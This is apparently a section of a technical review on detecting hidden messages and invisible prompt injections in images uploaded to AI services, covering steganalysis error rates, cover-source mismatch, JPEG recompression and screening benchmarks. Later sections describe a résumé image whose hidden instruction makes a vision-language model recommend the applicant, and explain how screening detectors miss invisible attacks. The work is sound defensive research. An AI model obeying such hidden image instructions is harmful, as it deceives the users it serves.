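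*MODE* (Butora and Bas, 2025) builds the threshold into the training. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold should be the score that only one cover image in 1,000 exceeds. A good estimate of that score would need about 10,000 images at once, but networks learn from small batches, and the researchers' graphics card could hold at most 64 images. The method therefore keeps track of the two highest-scoring cover images in the whole training set and adds them to every batch. It estimates the threshold by interpolating between the scores, then trains the network to separate the two classes at that threshold.

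They tested the method with SRNet on 10,000 grey-scale photographs, using 7,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The table shows how many stego images the network detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The last column assumes that one image in 10,000 contains a message.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with MODE | False alarms per hit with MODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 35.1% | 45.5% | 22 |
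| JPEG, quality 75 | 49.5% | 55.3% | 18 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 15.4% | 18.2% | 55 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 22.5% | 37.0% | 27 |

In the 2026 COMPROMIS report, Audigier and colleagues describe this method as substantially better than standard training. That is fair for uncompressed images and for JPEG quality 100, but the gain at quality 95 was under three percentage points. Butora and Bas themselves describe its advantage over other methods designed for few false alarms as small, and an older method did better at quality 75.

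The test was also too small to settle the question. With 2,000 cover images, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is two images, so a couple of unusual photographs can shift the result. Butora and Bas leave rates such as one in 100,000 to future work. To be 95% sure that a detector's rate is below one in 100,000, a researcher would have to run it on about 300,000 harmless images without a false alarm.

Some false alarms may be unavoidable because chance variations in the camera's noise cause them. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues took 503 raw photographs and simulated repeated exposures of each scene to estimate how much noise to expect at every pixel. They then looked for pixels with unusual noise in places a steganographer would likely change. Changing a relatively small number of these pixels by one level turned a strong false alarm into a correctly classified cover image. Similar changes in the opposite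 direction turned an image clearly classified as cover into a false alarm. They chose the pixels without using the detector, so the effect did not come from searching for its weaknesses. Two photographs of the same scene, taken a moment apart, could therefore get different results.

### Photographs from unfamiliar sources

Cover-source mismatch is the steganalysts' term for a difference between the training images and the images under examination. Denoising a photograph tends to make the residuals of neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, while sharpening tends to make them move in opposite directions. A detector trained on denoised photographs can therefore misjudge sharpened ones, and vice versa.

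Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, measured the problem on pictures from three Flickr users. Each user had taken thousands of pictures with one camera and one JPEG setting. A detector trained and tested on the same user's pictures made errors on only 1% to 3% of images. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose when the training images came from elsewhere.

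| Training images | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other photographs with the same JPEG setting | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| A mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| The closest of eight sources for each image | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| Photographs adapted to the user's processing | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

For the Sony pictures, the first row corresponds to a total error rate of 38%. Half of the test images contained messages, so the miss rate and the false positive rate add up to 76%. Depending on how the errors are split, the detector could miss as many as 76% of the images with messages or wrongly flag as many as 76% of those without.

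The method in the last row learns a small filter that imitates the user's unknown editing. It adjusts the filter until the residuals of other photographs vary and correlate like those of the user's pictures, then trains a detector on the filtered photographs. It needs 500 of the user's pictures, but not labels showing which ones contain messages. Abecidan and colleagues assume that all 500 went through the same processing and that the analyst knows the hiding method. An AI service would rarely have this much information, since one person may upload phone photographs, screenshots and downloaded pictures on the same day.

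Mismatch also affects more powerful detectors. *Stego Battlefield* describes a sender who hides a harmful picture or instruction in an ordinary-looking image, and a platform that inspects uploads. The sender chooses the image, what to hide in it and the hiding method. The sender may also know roughly how the platform processes uploads, but doesn't know the exact detector. The platform has only the uploaded file to inspect, but can train detectors on publicly available hiding methods.

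The cover images came from 7,200 ALASKA#2 photographs and the high-quality photographs of DIV2K. The hidden content came from 10,000 hateful memes and 520 harmful instructions. The researchers tested seven methods for hiding pictures, five for hiding text, and eight detectors (the rich model and seven neural networks).

When the training and test images matched, the two best networks had average F1 scores of at least 0.98 for hidden pictures and about 0.97 for hidden text. The rich model's averages were between 0.58 and 0.80. Most detectors took about 1.4 milliseconds per image on an H100 graphics card, so one card could check a million images in under half an hour.

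The scores fell sharply when the images came from the other collection. For one picture-hiding method, the F1 score of StegNet, one of the two best detectors, fell from 0.99 to 0.03. In a balanced test, a score of 0.03 means the detector caught at most about 3% of the stego images, whatever its false positive rate. Most of the neural networks still detected two of the picture-hiding methods easily across collections, so the effect depends on the hiding method as well as the photographs.

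Detectors failed similarly on hiding methods they had not been trained on. StegNet scored 0.98 on the picture-hiding method it was trained on but between 0.01 and 0.06 on three others. When detectors trained on hidden pictures were tested on hidden text, or the reverse, their average scores were between 0.10 and 0.30.

Even the matched scores do not show that a detector would be usable. *Stego Battlefield* uses balanced test sets and reports no separate false positive rate, although it lists a low one among the defender's goals. On a balanced test set, a detector could reach an F1 score of 0.997 by missing a few hostile images and raising no false alarms, or by catching every hostile image and wrongly flagging 0.6% of the harmless ones. If one image in 10,000 were hostile, the second detector would raise about 60 false alarms for each hostile image it caught.

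### What recompression removes

JPEG compression erases most small changes when it rounds the frequency values. If the rounding step is 10 and a hidden change raises a value from 12 to 13, both versions become 10. A change from 14.5 to 15.5 survives, because the first value becomes 10 and the second becomes 20. If the original values are spread evenly, a change of 1 disappears nine times in ten and grows to a full step of 10 one time in ten.

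JPEG compression and resizing destroy most hidden messages. In *Stego Battlefield*, no text-hiding method delivered a single instruction intact after JPEG compression, or after the researchers shrank the image to 75% of its size and enlarged it again. Both operations also badly damaged hidden pictures with most methods. The paper gives the JPEG quality as 95 in one place and 75 in another, so the strength of the compression is unclear.

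The researchers then uploaded ten images with hidden pictures to each of three social networks and downloaded them again. X and Instagram did not compress the images further, and the hidden pictures were still readable. Facebook compressed them, and none of the hidden pictures could be recovered. Ten images per network are too few to show how each site generally treats uploads, and sites can change their processing. A sender who anticipates the compression can partly compensate for it. In a simulation of Facebook's processing, doing so raised the quality of the recovered pictures from about 10 dB to 21 dB, at which they are recognisable but still poor.

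Adversarial perturbations can be harder to destroy than hidden text because the attacker needs only one wrong answer rather than thousands of correct bits. For example, the messages that Ghamizi and colleagues encoded as wrong classes mostly survived moderate JPEG compression with the best network. An AI service that recompresses every upload would therefore stop many hidden messages but could not rely on this to stop adversarial examples.

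Recompression also weakens the traces a steganalyser needs, since these consist of the same small changes. A service should therefore examine the file before recompressing it for the model. This doesn't help if another platform has already compressed the image. JPEG compatibility tests can still work then, but they look for edited blocks, not faint changes spread over the whole picture.

### Instructions hidden from people but not from the model

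Many AI services now use vision-language models that answer questions about images or act on their contents. An image can contain instructions to the model that the user never wrote, an attack called indirect prompt injection. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job applicant who uploads a résumé photograph containing a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant. A manager asks for a neutral summary, and the model recommends an interview instead. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the model's safety rules.

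Such an image is both a hidden message and an adversarial example. The attacker makes a small change that a person should not notice, and the model under attack acts as the decoder, without a code arranged in advance. The recovery rates in *Stego Battlefield* don't measure how well this works, because each hiding method used its own decoder. A vision-language model might not read or follow a message that survives an upload.

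Zhong and colleagues tested a detector that is partly forensic. Its first component uses only the image's frequency spectrum, combining the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy with a measure of how evenly the spectrum is spread. The second needs access to the model's image encoder. It hides a random 99% of the image, repeats this 50 times, and measures how the encoder's average output differs from its output for the complete image. It then compares this difference with the average for 32 known hostile images.

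On the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6, the spectrum alone had an AUC of about 87% for both hidden instructions and jailbreak images. Combining the components raised this to about 95%. The researchers chose the weights that gave the best results, so the combined figures may be slightly too high.

A detector with an AUC of 95% can still have a serious weakness. If 5% of harmless images score higher than every hostile image, and the other 95% score lower than every hostile image, the AUC is exactly 95%, but the detector can't catch any hostile images without also flagging 5% of harmless ones. Zhong and colleagues do not report detection at a fixed false positive rate, and their test of hidden instructions included only 25 harmless images, so a single false alarm would mean a false positive rate of 4%.

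In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested image screening for web agents, AI systems that browse websites and carry out tasks on them. They collected 2,022 malicious images and 948 harmless ones, including pictures from web pages and screenshots of whole pages. One of the detectors was simply GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a prompt asking whether the image contained an attack.

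| Kind of attack | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by JailGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Visible additions, such as pop-ups or messages (four attacks) | 75–94% | 4–8% |
| Changes people can't see (two attacks) | 0–3% | 4–13% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 4.5% |

JailGuard adapts an idea from research on adversarial examples, altering the image in several ways and checking whether a model's descriptions of the versions disagree. It did better than GPT-4o on invisible attacks but still missed at least 87% of them. Flagging an image whenever any of the five detectors raised an alarm caught 12% to 29% of the invisible attacks, with a false positive rate of 13.8%.

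A newer model might recognise more of the visible attacks than GPT-4o did. Reading the picture more carefully is less likely to help with invisible changes, which steganalysis is meant to find. Liu, Wang and colleagues didn't test a steganalyser such as SRNet, so their results don't show how well one would have done. They found that a detector trained on one attack was often poor at detecting others or flagged many harmless screenshots.

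*MPIDetector* (2026) notes that screening benchmarks for vision-language models typically leave out harmless user queries, which makes it impossible to measure false positives. Its own test added 1,072 harmless images. Even zero false alarms in a set that size would show only that the false-positive rate is probably below about one in 360.

*VLMShield* (2026) reports that its detector flagged nothing in two harmless collections similar to its training data, but flagged 0.16% and 3.67% of the items in two unfamiliar harmless collections. If one upload in 10,000 were hostile and the detector caught every one, these rates would produce about 16 and 367 false alarms for each hostile upload caught. An older detector, MirrorCheck, flagged between 7.9% and 10.6% of harmless material.

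False alarms also accumulate when an agent reads many items on one page. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that a combination of text detectors that flagged 2.5% of harmless passages would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages, given an average of 6.7 passages per page and independent errors. By the same arithmetic, an image detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would interrupt the agent on about one in 50 harmless pages with 20 pictures each.
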